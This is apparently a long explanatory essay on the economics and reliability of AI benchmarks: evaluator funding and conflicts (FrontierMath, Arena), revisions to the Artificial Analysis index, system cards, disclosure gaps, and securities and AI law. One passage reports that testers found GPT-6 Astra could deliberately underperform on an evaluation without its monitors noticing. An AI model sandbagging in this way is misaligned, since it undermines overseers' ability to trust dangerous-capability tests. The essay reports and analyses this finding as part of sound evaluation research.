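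METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities among other things, is another non-profit that relies on donations. Both organisations need developers' permission to test a model before its release. OpenAI gave METR early access to GPT-4.5, for example, and let Epoch test GPT-5.4 before its release. A developer that dislikes an evaluator's results can refuse access next time, or insist on a confidentiality agreement. In *What is Epoch?* (2025), Epoch AI gave such agreements as a reason it hesitated to do pre-release testing. Developers have much less power over tests of released models, because anyone with an account can run them.

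### FrontierMath

Epoch announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard unpublished mathematics problems, in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed, and many of them believed no developer would see their work. On 20 December OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a score of about 25% on the benchmark. Epoch's paper acknowledged OpenAI's support for the first time that same day.

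The acknowledgement didn't mention that OpenAI could see the problems. That came out after a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew attention to the arrangement. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to all the problems and solutions except for a held-out set of 50, which Epoch was still finalising. OpenAI would get the questions in that set but not the solutions.

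Epoch's accounts of the secrecy differ slightly. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch wrote in reply to the LessWrong post that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the funder or the data access until around the launch of o3. Epoch later stated that it needed permission to name OpenAI publicly, but could always have told the mathematicians that an AI company was paying. It told only those who asked.

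Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Several people replied that this didn't go far enough. A developer can test many small experimental models on a benchmark and keep whichever changes raise the score, without training on the problems. Epoch's lead mathematician said that he personally believed OpenAI's 25% score, but that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on held-out problems.

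Epoch's scores for o3 were later lower than OpenAI's. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used better software around the model or more computing power. It also suggests that the difference may have come from the problems, since OpenAI used an earlier set of 180 and Epoch used a later set of 290. None of these explanations requires OpenAI to have misused its access.

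If the access helped OpenAI's models, they should do better on problems whose solutions OpenAI has than on the held-out ones. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares the two for GPT-5.4 Pro. On the main set, the model solved 52% of the 237 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the 53 held-out ones. On Tier 4, a smaller set of harder problems, it solved 25% of the 28 whose solutions OpenAI had and 55% of the 20 held-out ones. The two differences are in opposite directions, and neither is statistically significant.

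This is mildly reassuring, but the samples are too small to rule out a substantial advantage. The main-set result is compatible with anything from a 5-point disadvantage to a 25-point advantage on the problems OpenAI had solutions for. OpenAI also had the questions for the 53 held-out problems, so they weren't completely unseen. The held-out Tier 4 problems are a cleaner test, because OpenAI had neither the questions nor the solutions. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, also did well on them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that five of the eight problems GPT-5 Pro solved were held out.

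Epoch has since promised to tell contributors who is paying, name the funders when it releases a benchmark, keep ownership of future benchmarks and offer every developer the same access. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* describes a newer collection of unsolved problems. Epoch sells access to the programs that check answers to these problems and commits not to give anyone exclusive use. It also held back about 42% of the original Tier 4 problems, compared with solutions to 18% of the main set, but OpenAI kept its exclusive access to the rest. Epoch acknowledged in 2025 that this had "diminished confidence in FrontierMath results for OpenAI models".

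### How close is this to issuer-pays?

Most of the payments from developers are for private tests, not for a place in a public ranking. The two have different counterparts in the bond market:

| | Corporate bonds | Mortgage securities and CDOs | Public AI rankings | Private AI tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the rater? | Moody's and S&P rated almost every public US bond anyway | The bank selling them | The evaluator decides which public models to test | The developer |
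| Who pays? | Usually the borrower | The bank | Grants or the evaluator's other business | The developer |
| Can the customer withhold a bad result? | Rarely | Yes | No, once Arena starts testing a public model | Yes |
| Does the rater publish unasked? | Usually | No | Yes | No |
| When do errors show? | When borrowers default, often years later | In a housing slump | Within days if large, perhaps never if small | Possibly after the model's release |

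Public AI rankings are most like corporate bond ratings, which seem to be only slightly higher because issuers pay for them. Private tests are more like the ratings of mortgage securities, where the issuer could turn down a disappointing rating. An unpublished result can't mislead investors directly, but it can help a developer choose which version of a model to release. The developer can't stop Artificial Analysis from ranking that version, but it doesn't have to mention the rank.

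Users can try a model as soon as it comes out, which is why the difference between Meta's two versions of Maverick became obvious within days. Mistakes in a test can last much longer. In June 2026, 19 months after announcing FrontierMath, Epoch released a new version that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch lists OpenAI as the client for an audit of the benchmark's data that year, so a developer's money can also help correct a test. But AI has no equivalent of a borrower's default, so if a model's rating is 10 points too high, no later event is certain to reveal it.

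### Reputation or capture?

Evaluators' main defence is that a biased ranking would be worthless. SiliconANGLE attributed Arena's $600 million valuation largely to its neutrality, and the founders of Artificial Analysis say there would be no point in their work if it weren't independent. The rating agencies said much the same, but AI evaluators have another reason to be careful. A borrower loses little when an agency inflates someone else's rating, whereas a model can rise in a ranking only if another falls. The developer of the model that falls may be a paying customer, with engineers who can check the result. Staff at Cohere, for example, led the study that exposed the extent of private testing on Arena.

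Critics worry about capture, in which an evaluator gradually comes to serve the interests of those who pay it. Competition between customers doesn't prevent favours that suit all of them. The big developers might all like more private testing, more user data and fewer tests that make every model look bad. Smaller developers and the public, who bring in much less money, would lose out. Customers unhappy with Arena also have few alternatives. Yupp, a similar company, closed in March 2026 after raising $33 million.

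As with the rating agencies, reputation is also a weaker deterrent when favouritism is hard to detect. Suppose a customer who pays Arena $10 million a year wants a favour, and exposure would halve Arena's $1.7 billion valuation. If the chance of exposure is 5%, the expected loss is $42.5 million and Arena should refuse, but at 1% the expected loss is $8.5 million, less than one year's fees. Arena would be foolish to change a score for money, but a small change to how often a model appears, or to which votes count as suspicious, would be much harder to trace.

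No published study shows that payment has changed a model's position in an AI ranking. The Cohere-led study found that big developers had advantages on Arena. Fees from the paid AI Evaluations service can't have caused those advantages, because the study's evidence ends in April 2025, five months before the service began.

The lack of evidence is only slightly reassuring, because researchers don't have the data they would need to find any. Arena's switch to charging developers in September 2025 would allow a study like the one Jiang and colleagues did of S&P. Researchers could check whether the models of developers who paid Arena rose there relative to their Intelligence Index scores, while other developers' models did not. They would need to know which developers paid and when, which Arena doesn't appear to have published.

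## How do the tests themselves change?

Artificial Analysis published nine versions of its Intelligence Index between January and November 2026. By the end of October, none of the ten tests in January's version remained in its original form. A developer that had planned its training around the index would have had to keep adjusting as the tests changed. The October revision moved Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro from fourth place to ninth, four days after the model's release.

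### One index through 2026

The table shows the five main revisions. The other four mostly changed how Artificial Analysis graded answers. In a held-out test, the evaluator keeps the questions or answers from developers.

| Version | Added or upgraded | Dropped | Weight of held-out tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0, January | GDPval-AA (office work), AA-Omniscience (knowledge), CritPt (physics research) | MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench | Not stated |
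| 4.1, June | Harder versions of GDPval-AA and two other agent tests | IFBench | About 20% |
| 4.2, September | AA-Briefcase (long office projects), GDP.pdf (long documents) | GPQA Diamond | 40% |
| 4.3, September | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks), AutomationBench-AA (business software) | τ³-Banking (customer service) | 45% |
| 5.0, October | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, and revised versions of Humanity's Last Exam, CritPt and AA-Omniscience | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR | 60% |

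January's revision cut the leading scores from 73 to 50 or below, VentureBeat reported, although the models hadn't changed. A score therefore means little without its version number. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 57 in April, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), then 46 in June and 30 by the end of September. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Google's next big model scored 53. An investor who remembered the 57 might have thought Google's models were getting worse, but the new model was 23 points ahead of the old one on the same version. In October Artificial Analysis also launched a Progress Index, which puts models from different periods on a single scale.

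The evaluator also has to decide when to revise its tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) said in September that it had held back updates to keep its index stable through major launches, but that models were now improving too quickly to wait. A stable index makes it easier to compare a new model with last month's, but it also gives developers longer to train for the same tests.

Version 5 came out four days after K3.1 Pro and one day before Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis had been working on it for months, and launches are so frequent that almost any date would have been close to one, so there is no reason to think it chose the date to help or hurt either company.

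### Saturation, gaming and paid work

A test is saturated when the best models all score so high that it no longer separates them. Artificial Analysis (2026) cited saturation when it dropped IFBench, a test of following instructions, in June. It cited saturation again in September when it dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that it still called exceptional.

An evaluator can sometimes keep a saturated test useful by dropping the easy questions. CritPt v2 has 70 physics problems, but seven leading models solved 30 of them on every attempt, so the index uses only the other 40. On those, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 72% and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 45%, a gap of 27 points. If both also solved all 30 easy problems, they would score 84% and 69% on the full set, a gap of only 15 points. Dropping the easy problems therefore makes the same difference in ability look almost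 twice as large.

Artificial Analysis says it is using more private tests because of gaming. Models can score high on a public test because they improved or because they had seen the answers, so gaming could be partly responsible for saturation. CritPt helps distinguish these explanations because its answers are private. Its best score was 11.5% in January, and by October the best was 72% on a harder selection of problems. The newer version lets models run code, which probably accounts for some of the rise, but leaked answers are unlikely to account for much of it. Public tests have therefore probably become saturated largely because models improved.

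Mistakes in a test also matter more as scores rise. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified in early 2026 because many of the problems its models still failed had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions, and because leading models could reproduce some of the published fixes from memory. When scores on such a test are already high, a further gain may mean only that a model has memorized what the faulty checks require.

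Demand for tests of paid work better explains some changes. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations and asks for professional work such as slides and spreadsheets. Artificial Analysis added its own version to its index in January, when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the top score. By June, that version had the largest weight in the index, at 20%. It was not saturated, as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the next model by 180 rating points.

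Artificial Analysis halved GDPval-AA's weight in its index in September and dropped the test in October, without giving a reason. By then the index included AA-Briefcase, which tests similar work within simulated projects lasting several weeks. Its tasks are private, unlike GDPval-AA's public ones. Buyers' interest in office work probably led Artificial Analysis to add GDPval-AA, and worries about gaming may have been part of why it dropped the test.

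The move towards office work hasn't been steady. Tests of office work and customer service rose from 34% of the index in June to 40% in September, then fell to 25% in October. But the October version includes another kind of paid work through FrontierCode 2.0, which grades a model's changes to real software projects on whether the projects' maintainers would accept them.

### The October re-ranking

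K3.1 Pro entered the index in fourth place with 55 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Franzen wrote that it looked like a historic release because of its high scores on outside benchmarks. Three days later, its score fell to 46 points under version 5 of the index. Pearl (2026) reported in *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated, Dealing a Major Blow* that it had dropped to ninth place.

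Artificial Analysis (2026) noted in announcing the new version that the gap between the leading model and the best open-weight model had grown from 3 points to 12. Both figures count K3.1 Pro as open-weight, although Moonshot did not plan to release the weights until 4 November. The Decoder put the gap between the leading model and the best one people could already download at 12 points before the revision and 26 after. Epoch AI, which has its own index, found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January. That is good evidence of a real gap, but the two scales are too different to show whether 3 or 12 points is the better estimate.

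Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place the next day with 59 points, one more than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Gemini led on four of the nine tests and was available only to selected users, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Google put the new rank in the second sentence of its announcement.

A one-point lead is very small. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 tasks and makes up 15% of the index, so solving five more of them adds about a point. In January VentureBeat reported that Artificial Analysis put the index's margin of error at less than one point either way. But that estimate came from running the same tests repeatedly, so it doesn't include how much scores would vary with a different choice of tasks.

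Pearl suggests that the private tests were meant to curb "benchmaxxing", or preparing models specifically for public tests. If Moonshot had done this, K3.1 Pro should lose points when private tests replace public ones. Individual models' scores before and after two of the revisions only partly support this explanation.

| Revision | Model | Developer's country | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
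| June | GPT-5.5 | United States | 60 | 55 | −5 |
| June | Gemini 3.1 Pro | United States | 57 | 46 | −11 |
| June | Kimi K2.6 | China | 54 | 43 | −11 |
| June | DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 52 | 44 | −8 |
| October | GPT-6 Astra | United States | 53 | 57 | +4 |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | United States | 53 | 50 | −3 |
| October | Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 55 | 46 | −9 |

The June revision added no private tests, yet GPT-5.5's lead over Kimi K2.6 grew from 6 points to 12. Harder tests can therefore widen the gap even when no more of them are private. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost as many points as Kimi K2.6, so large drops aren't limited to Chinese models.

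Four tests account for nearly all of the 12-point gap between K3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 on version 5. The last column shows the difference between the two models' scores on each test, multiplied by the test's weight. K3.1 Pro's FrontierCode figure comes from a Chinese news report, *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026).

| Test | Held-out? | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 | Weight | Contribution to the gap |
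|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | No | 34% | 59% | 15% | 3.8 points |
| HLE-Diamond | No | 37% | 68% | 10% | 3.1 points |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Yes | 25.5% | 46% | 15% | 3.1 points |
| CritPt v2 | Yes | 45% | 61% | 10% | 1.6 points |

More than half of the gap comes from the two public tests. Terminal-Bench-Science was new to the index, so a developer would have had little reason to train for it, and a low score there fits either explanation. HLE-Diamond, however, is a cleaned-up selection from Humanity's Last Exam, a public test that the index had used for months. A developer that had trained hard on public questions should have done well on it, but K3.1 Pro scored little more than half as high as Opus 5.5.

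The best evidence of overfitting, or training too closely to particular tests, is in coding. K3.1 Pro had the highest score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which is public, but did poorly on FrontierCode 2.0, which is private. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash beat K3.1 Pro on FrontierCode with 28%, despite being 14 points behind it on the whole index. But the two tests measure different things, because a change to a program can work and still be too untidy for a maintainer to accept. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 25.7% on FrontierCode, almost the same as K3.1 Pro.

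K3.1 Pro also did well on some private tests, so it can't have learned only the public ones. On AA-Briefcase it was rated 1678, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon's 1609. Its predecessor, K3, came second on the same test in July, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026).

The physicist Stephen Hsu, whom Pearl quotes, had another explanation. He thought American models were ahead in mathematics and science, and wrote after talking to many Chinese developers that they "have not prioritized this area at all". He offered no data, but the scores fit his explanation, since the three scientific and academic tests in the table account for about 8.5 of the 12 points. Other open-weight models did even worse on Terminal-Bench-Science. The best one with released weights scored 13%, and most of those tested scored below 10%.

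The weight of such tests rose only from 30% to 35% in October, if the earlier figure includes SciCode, a test of scientific programming. K3.1 Pro's fall therefore probably has more to do with harder science questions than with the new weights. Overfitting may have lowered its coding score by a few points, but weakness in science seems to explain more of the gap. Testing K3.1 Pro on fresh questions like those in the tests that Artificial Analysis dropped would check for overfitting more directly, but nobody appears to have done this.

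### What a commercial index leaves out

The Intelligence Index is mostly text and almost entirely in English. Artificial Analysis tests other languages, speech and visual reasoning separately. The index also hasn't included conversations with customers since September, when AutomationBench-AA replaced the customer service test. In AA-Briefcase, the model gets its instructions and files at the start and can't ask anyone a question, so the test doesn't reward checking what a user wants before starting work.

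The main index doesn't test whether a model refuses dangerous requests. On 1 December 2026 Artificial Analysis launched a separate Safety Index, which measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. A developer can therefore reach first place on the main index, the one Google chose to advertise, without improving its model's safety.

Cost isn't part of the score either, although the site reports it. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 on version 5, three points below Claude Opus 5.5, at about an eighth of the cost per task. Most developers also let users choose how much computing a model uses for an answer. Headline scores usually come from the highest setting, so a company that uses a low setting to save money gets much worse performance than the headline score suggests. Opus 5.5 scores 58 at its highest setting but 35 at its lowest, which costs a tenth as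 much.

These choices are reasonable for a firm that sells advice to companies buying AI for office work and programming, but they suit teachers and patients less well. This matters because developers that want a high rank have little reason to spend money on abilities the index doesn't measure.

### Do private tests bring scores closer to what users get?

Dave and colleagues studied this with their simulation, which covers 40 months and includes six developers, an evaluator, a regulator, the media, four types of funder and 51 groups of users. Each developer's model has a level for each of six abilities: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and working as an agent. Each benchmark and each group of users weights these abilities differently.

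The simulated developers see their scores but not a benchmark's exact weights. Every month they update their guesses about the weights and divide their budgets between research, safety and product development. Users choose a developer partly on its published scores, then find out how well its model meets their needs. In some runs, language models make the decisions for the developers, funders and regulator. In other runs, fixed rules determine those decisions.

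The main result is the score-satisfaction gap, a benchmark's published score minus user satisfaction. Users whose needs are closest to what the benchmark measures count most in the satisfaction figure. Across the 13 benchmarks, reasoning and coding get more weight than users give them, so developers that follow the scores put too much into those two abilities.

Switching from public to private tests narrowed the gap on ten of the 13 benchmarks in the runs with language models. It widened the gap on the other three (instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning) in all ten runs. With fixed rules, the gap narrowed on nine benchmarks.

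The gap can widen because private questions may require a slightly different mix of abilities from public ones. Suppose a model has a level of 80 in reasoning and 50 in knowledge. Doctors need a mix of 35% reasoning and 65% knowledge, and a public medical test uses the same weights, so the model's score and its usefulness to doctors are both 60.5. If the private questions are 55% reasoning and 45% knowledge, the score rises to 66.5. The model is no more useful to doctors, so the private score is 6 points too high.

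On a test that mainly requires reasoning, the same kind of shift lowers the score, which narrows the gap if the public score was already too high.

The finding depends heavily on how the simulation represents secrecy. Dave and colleagues chose the private weights and did not check whether any real private test differs from its public counterpart in this way. When they gave the private tests the same weights as the public ones, the consistent pattern disappeared. When they started the simulation with a different set of benchmarks, the clinical and legal gaps never widened in the runs with fixed rules. When they counted only the users who care most about safety, four of the 13 results changed direction.

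The paper also infers users' needs from evidence about how different occupations use AI, without asking users to rank those needs. Its simulation has only one evaluator, so nobody can turn to a rival ranking. The result is best read as a reason to check what private tests measure, because it can't show how often the problem occurs in practice. FrontierCode 2.0 would be a good private test to check first. If it measures different skills from Terminal-Bench, K3.1 Pro could score lower on it even if Moonshot had never trained for a test.

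Dave and colleagues also made the evaluator a company that depends on developers' money. Developers could pay for up to ten attempts a month and have only the best one count, and paying customers got early information about new tests. In two runs with language models, the average gap widened by 0.011 and 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1. A wider gap is what one would expect, but two runs would move in the same direction half the time by chance. The experiment also left out the usual delay in reporting private scores, to make the effect as large as possible.

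The effect on competition was even less clear. Market concentration fell slightly in those two runs but rose slightly, on average, in 30 comparisons using fixed rules, and neither change is well established.

### What secrecy costs in outside checking

Moonshot can download HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, run K3.1 Pro on them and challenge a score it thinks is wrong. But it can't do this for the tests that make up 60% of the index, and neither can an investor who wants to know whether the model's fall was justified.

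Outsiders are also less likely to find mistakes in a private test. OpenAI could examine the faulty checks in SWE-bench Verified because anyone can download the problems. Epoch took 19 months to deal with the errors in FrontierMath, whose problems are mostly private. Artificial Analysis found ambiguous and mistaken questions in its own AA-Omniscience and removed or rewrote them in the October version. In November, it regraded every model on CritPt v2 after the test's developers improved the grading. Anyone who relied on the earlier scores had to trust the evaluator to find these errors.

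Secrecy also makes it harder to check the judges. Language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google grade the work in AA-Briefcase, and an OpenAI model helps to grade FrontierCode. Using three judges reduces the risk that one favours its own developer's models, but none comes from Moonshot, Meta or any other developer. In Bansal and Maini's experiment, each judge favoured the copy trained on its own answers, which suggests that this could matter. K3.1 Pro's high rating on AA-Briefcase makes a very large bias unlikely. If the tasks and answers were public, other researchers could repeat the grading with different judges and measure any smaller bias.

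Artificial Analysis partly makes up for this by publishing its prompts, weights and choice of judges. It has also released a public sample of AA-Omniscience questions, adjusted so that models score about the same on it as on the private set. Outsiders can use the sample to see what kind of questions the test contains, but they can't tell from it how many of the hidden ones are wrong, especially since the evaluator picked the sample.

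Private questions also don't stay completely private. Most leading models run only on computers that their developers control or rent, so the evaluator has to send the questions there. A developer could keep the questions, work out the answers and train its next model on them, and outsiders would find that hard to detect. Evaluators can run open-weight models on their own machines, so secrecy protects the test better against developers that release their weights.

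## What do companies disclose about their own tests?

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a report on its own tests, called a system card or model card. Some are very long, such as Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which has 319 pages according to jc-aiwiki's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*. Even a long report can omit what an outsider would need to repeat a single test. The new laws on AI testing do little to change this, because they mostly concern catastrophic risks, not the scores that attract customers and investors.

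### Three system cards from 2026

A system card describes how a model behaves as well as what it can do. Anthropic's cards cover whether the model refuses harmful requests, whether a criminal could use it to run an online influence campaign, and how well it resists instructions hidden in the material it reads. They also give some of the settings behind the scores. For Mythos 5, Anthropic used the highest effort setting and reported the average of five trials rather than the best one.

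It is less obvious which product earned the scores. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as two configurations of one model. Mythos 5 went to a few trusted partners. Fable 5, the public version, has safeguards that pass some requests, especially about biology and cybersecurity, to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. For tests that set off the safeguards, Anthropic's launch table gave the Mythos 5 score. LLM Stats, a site that compares models, put the public version's scores beside them:

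| Test | Mythos 5, as reported | Fable 5, as the public gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 88.0% | 84.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 64.5% | about 57.9% |
| BioMysteryBench, hard questions | 46.1% | about 40.0% |
| ExploitBench (attacking software) | 78.0% | about 40.0% |
| HealthBench Professional | 66.0% | about 56.9% |

Of the five figures for Fable 5, only the Terminal-Bench score was measured, in a run where 20.9% of trials switched to Opus 4.8. The other four are Opus 4.8's own scores. They would be accurate for Fable 5 only if its safeguards triggered on nearly every question, so they are probably too low.

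*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that several outside organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some prompts and sent others to Opus 4.8. On one test, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%.

Anthropic also corrected the card after publishing it. The first version described a change to the grading of a test called BenchCAD, but the published scores came from tests run before Anthropic made that change. Anthropic deserves credit for the correction. An outsider would have struggled to make it, because Anthropic had used its own internal version of the test.

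OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports a more worrying result. Testers who pushed the model to evade its monitors found that it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected. This makes a low score on a test of dangerous abilities weaker evidence of safety than it used to be, but it doesn't show that Astra's published scores are too low, because the testers had to provoke the behaviour. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes praise from customers such as the legal software company Harvey, which had early access.

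Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) is a summary that offers "essential information". For the full results, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page refers readers to separate safety reports.

Some versions of a model have no card. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 covered the Thinking version but not GPT-5.4 Pro, the version Epoch compared on held-out FrontierMath problems. Fortune reported that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 in 2025 because the company didn't consider it a frontier model. Google said that year that it would publish a fuller safety report once per model family. The policy expert Kevin Bankston objected that a version tuned for coding or cybersecurity can behave very differently from the model it came from, as Meta's two versions of Maverick did.

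### How much is missing?

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) is the largest audit of these reports. It collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and checked whether each came with the minimum information needed to rerun the test. For an ordinary benchmark, the minimum was two settings: the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, and the maximum answer length. At least one required item was missing for 96.5% of results. For tests of agents, which also require a description of the surrounding software and its limits, no result included everything.

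Developers disclosed none of the basic settings for 180 combinations of model and benchmark that outside testers had also reported, while the outside testers disclosed 16.6% on average.

These figures partly reflect the audit's reliance on databases and leaderboards, which meant that a setting mentioned on page 200 of a developer's system card could count as missing. Some omissions also matter more than others. But the audit also found that 98.2% of the combinations had a score from only one party, which better record-keeping wouldn't fix. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Some of those differences will be due to chance, since the threshold doesn't account for the size of the test.

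The scores that outsiders check least tend to be commercially valuable ones. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks, compared with 0.8% on safety benchmarks.

Readers can't interpret a score from the test settings alone, even if the developer lists them all. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological danger, developers would state which scores would show that a model has a dangerous ability and which would show that it doesn't. They would also state whether they chose those ranges before or after running the test, because a developer that chooses afterwards can set the threshold for danger just above its own result.

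Companies sometimes disclose less over time. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) grades developers on what they reveal about their models. All nine companies included in both 2024 and 2025 wrote their own reports in 2024, but in 2025 the index's researchers had to write Anthropic's and Mistral's. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not disclose a provider in 2025.

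### What investors read

Professional investors cite benchmark scores, though not always as the main reason to buy. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) rated Anthropic 9.0 on its ability to hold off competitors. The first evidence it gave was that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repair, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%. But PitchBook argued that Anthropic's real protection was its coding product, Claude Code, which had $2.5 billion in annual recurring revenue and 54% of the corporate market.

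Companies also cite rankings in their prospectuses, the documents that describe them to investors before a share sale. Zhipu's prospectus for its Hong Kong listing in January 2026 ranked its GLM-4.5 model third in the world on a set of 12 benchmarks. Readers of such a ranking need to know who picked the benchmarks, which rival models were included, and the date. By the time Zhipu's shares collapsed in July, its models had many new competitors.

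Anthropic filed its US prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. Its risk section has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Anthropic warns there that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

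A company has a legal reason to list every risk it can think of, because investors can't easily complain later about a danger it warned them of. A long list therefore doesn't show which risks the company takes seriously. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the filing plays down existential risk, mentioning it only briefly and treating alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend, mostly as an ordinary engineering matter. He also points out that the core of Anthropic's business plan is to have AI improve AI. Tests of how well Claude does AI research therefore measure both the company's prospects and one of the dangers it warns about.

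### When is a misleading score illegal?

The main US rule against securities fraud, Rule 10b-5, covers private companies that sell shares as well as listed ones. It bans false statements of material fact. The Supreme Court has held that a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it significantly changed the total mix of information. A false coding score could easily be material for a company that mostly sells a coding model. For Meta, which earns nearly all its money from advertising, an inflated Arena rank for Llama 4 would be much harder to call material.

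The rule also covers half-truths, statements that mislead because of what they leave out. In Macquarie v. Moab (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence alone doesn't break this part of the rule, so a developer is probably safe if it never mentions a test it did badly on. It runs a greater risk if it claims to lead "on coding benchmarks" without mentioning the three where it trailed.

Courts disregard puffery, which is praise too vague for a sensible investor to rely on. OpenAI's description of Astra as the best model for software engineering "to date" is close to puffery because it names no test, whereas a claim that a model scored 100% on a named benchmark is either true or false.

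Investors sued Upstart, which uses AI to assess borrowers, after its shares collapsed. In 2023 a federal judge in Ohio dismissed parts of the case that rested on the company's general praise for its model. The judge let investors challenge the company's claim that the model approved more borrowers at lower interest rates without extra losses, which is a performance comparison much like a benchmark result.

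The government's cases have involved cruder claims. In 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had advertised AI they didn't really use. In 2025 prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with telling investors that AI completed its purchases when the actual automation rate was effectively zero. No US court appears to have ruled on a misleading benchmark score.

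An investor who sued over a false score would also have to prove that the falsehood caused a loss, usually with an event study. Suppose a developer admits that it inflated a score, and its shares fall 6% on a day when the market falls 2%. With a beta of 2, the market's fall accounts for 4 points of that drop, leaving an abnormal return of −2%. If the shares typically move 3% a day for reasons unrelated to the market, the investor can't show that the admission had any effect. Economists have struggled to separate the effect of a score from that of other news, and the same difficulty would protect a developer in court.

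The law is much stricter about the document that registers shares for sale. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, buyers don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them, and the company has to show that something else caused their losses. An inflated score is therefore a far greater legal risk for the company in a prospectus like Anthropic's than on a launch page.

### What California and the EU require

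California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. When their developers release a new one, those with annual revenue above $500 million must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results and say how far outside evaluators took part. The law defines catastrophic risk roughly as the risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

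The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about such risks, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and bad publicity would probably hurt a company like Anthropic more, since it has $131 billion on hand by Mowshowitz's count. A developer may also redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, as long as it explains what kind of information it removed and why.

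The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but following it is one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, developers of the most powerful models send the EU's AI Office a detailed report before release, while the public gets a summary at most. The report must include at least five samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The samples must be chosen at random, which keeps developers from picking only flattering ones.

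The code generally calls for independent outsiders to test these models too. "External testing" could mean a month of testing with the safeguards off or a weekend with the ordinary product, and company reports often don't make clear which. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes standard levels of access, based on how much of the model testers can reach, what the developer tells them and how long they have.

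Neither California law nor the EU code requires a developer to explain an ordinary coding score to the public. Securities law punishes false claims about such scores after the fact, but doesn't prescribe which test settings to publish. A developer can comply with all three and still publish a headline score that nobody else can reproduce.

### Danger as a selling point

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, the company had shown that the model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities by itself. That ability makes a model dangerous, but also valuable to anyone who has to defend computers. By announcing the restriction, Anthropic gave a safety warning and also let investors know that it had a model too powerful to sell normally.

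Withholding a product costs money, which makes the warning more believable than a boast on a launch page. But the cost was limited, because the selected organisations got access and Anthropic launched Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards, about two months later.

Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June. It found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped, putting it about seven months ahead of the trend, but couldn't tell whether the model was much better in practice at finding them. So Anthropic's alarm had a solid basis, though a reader could easily have thought the advance was broader. Epoch has worked for both Anthropic and its main rivals.

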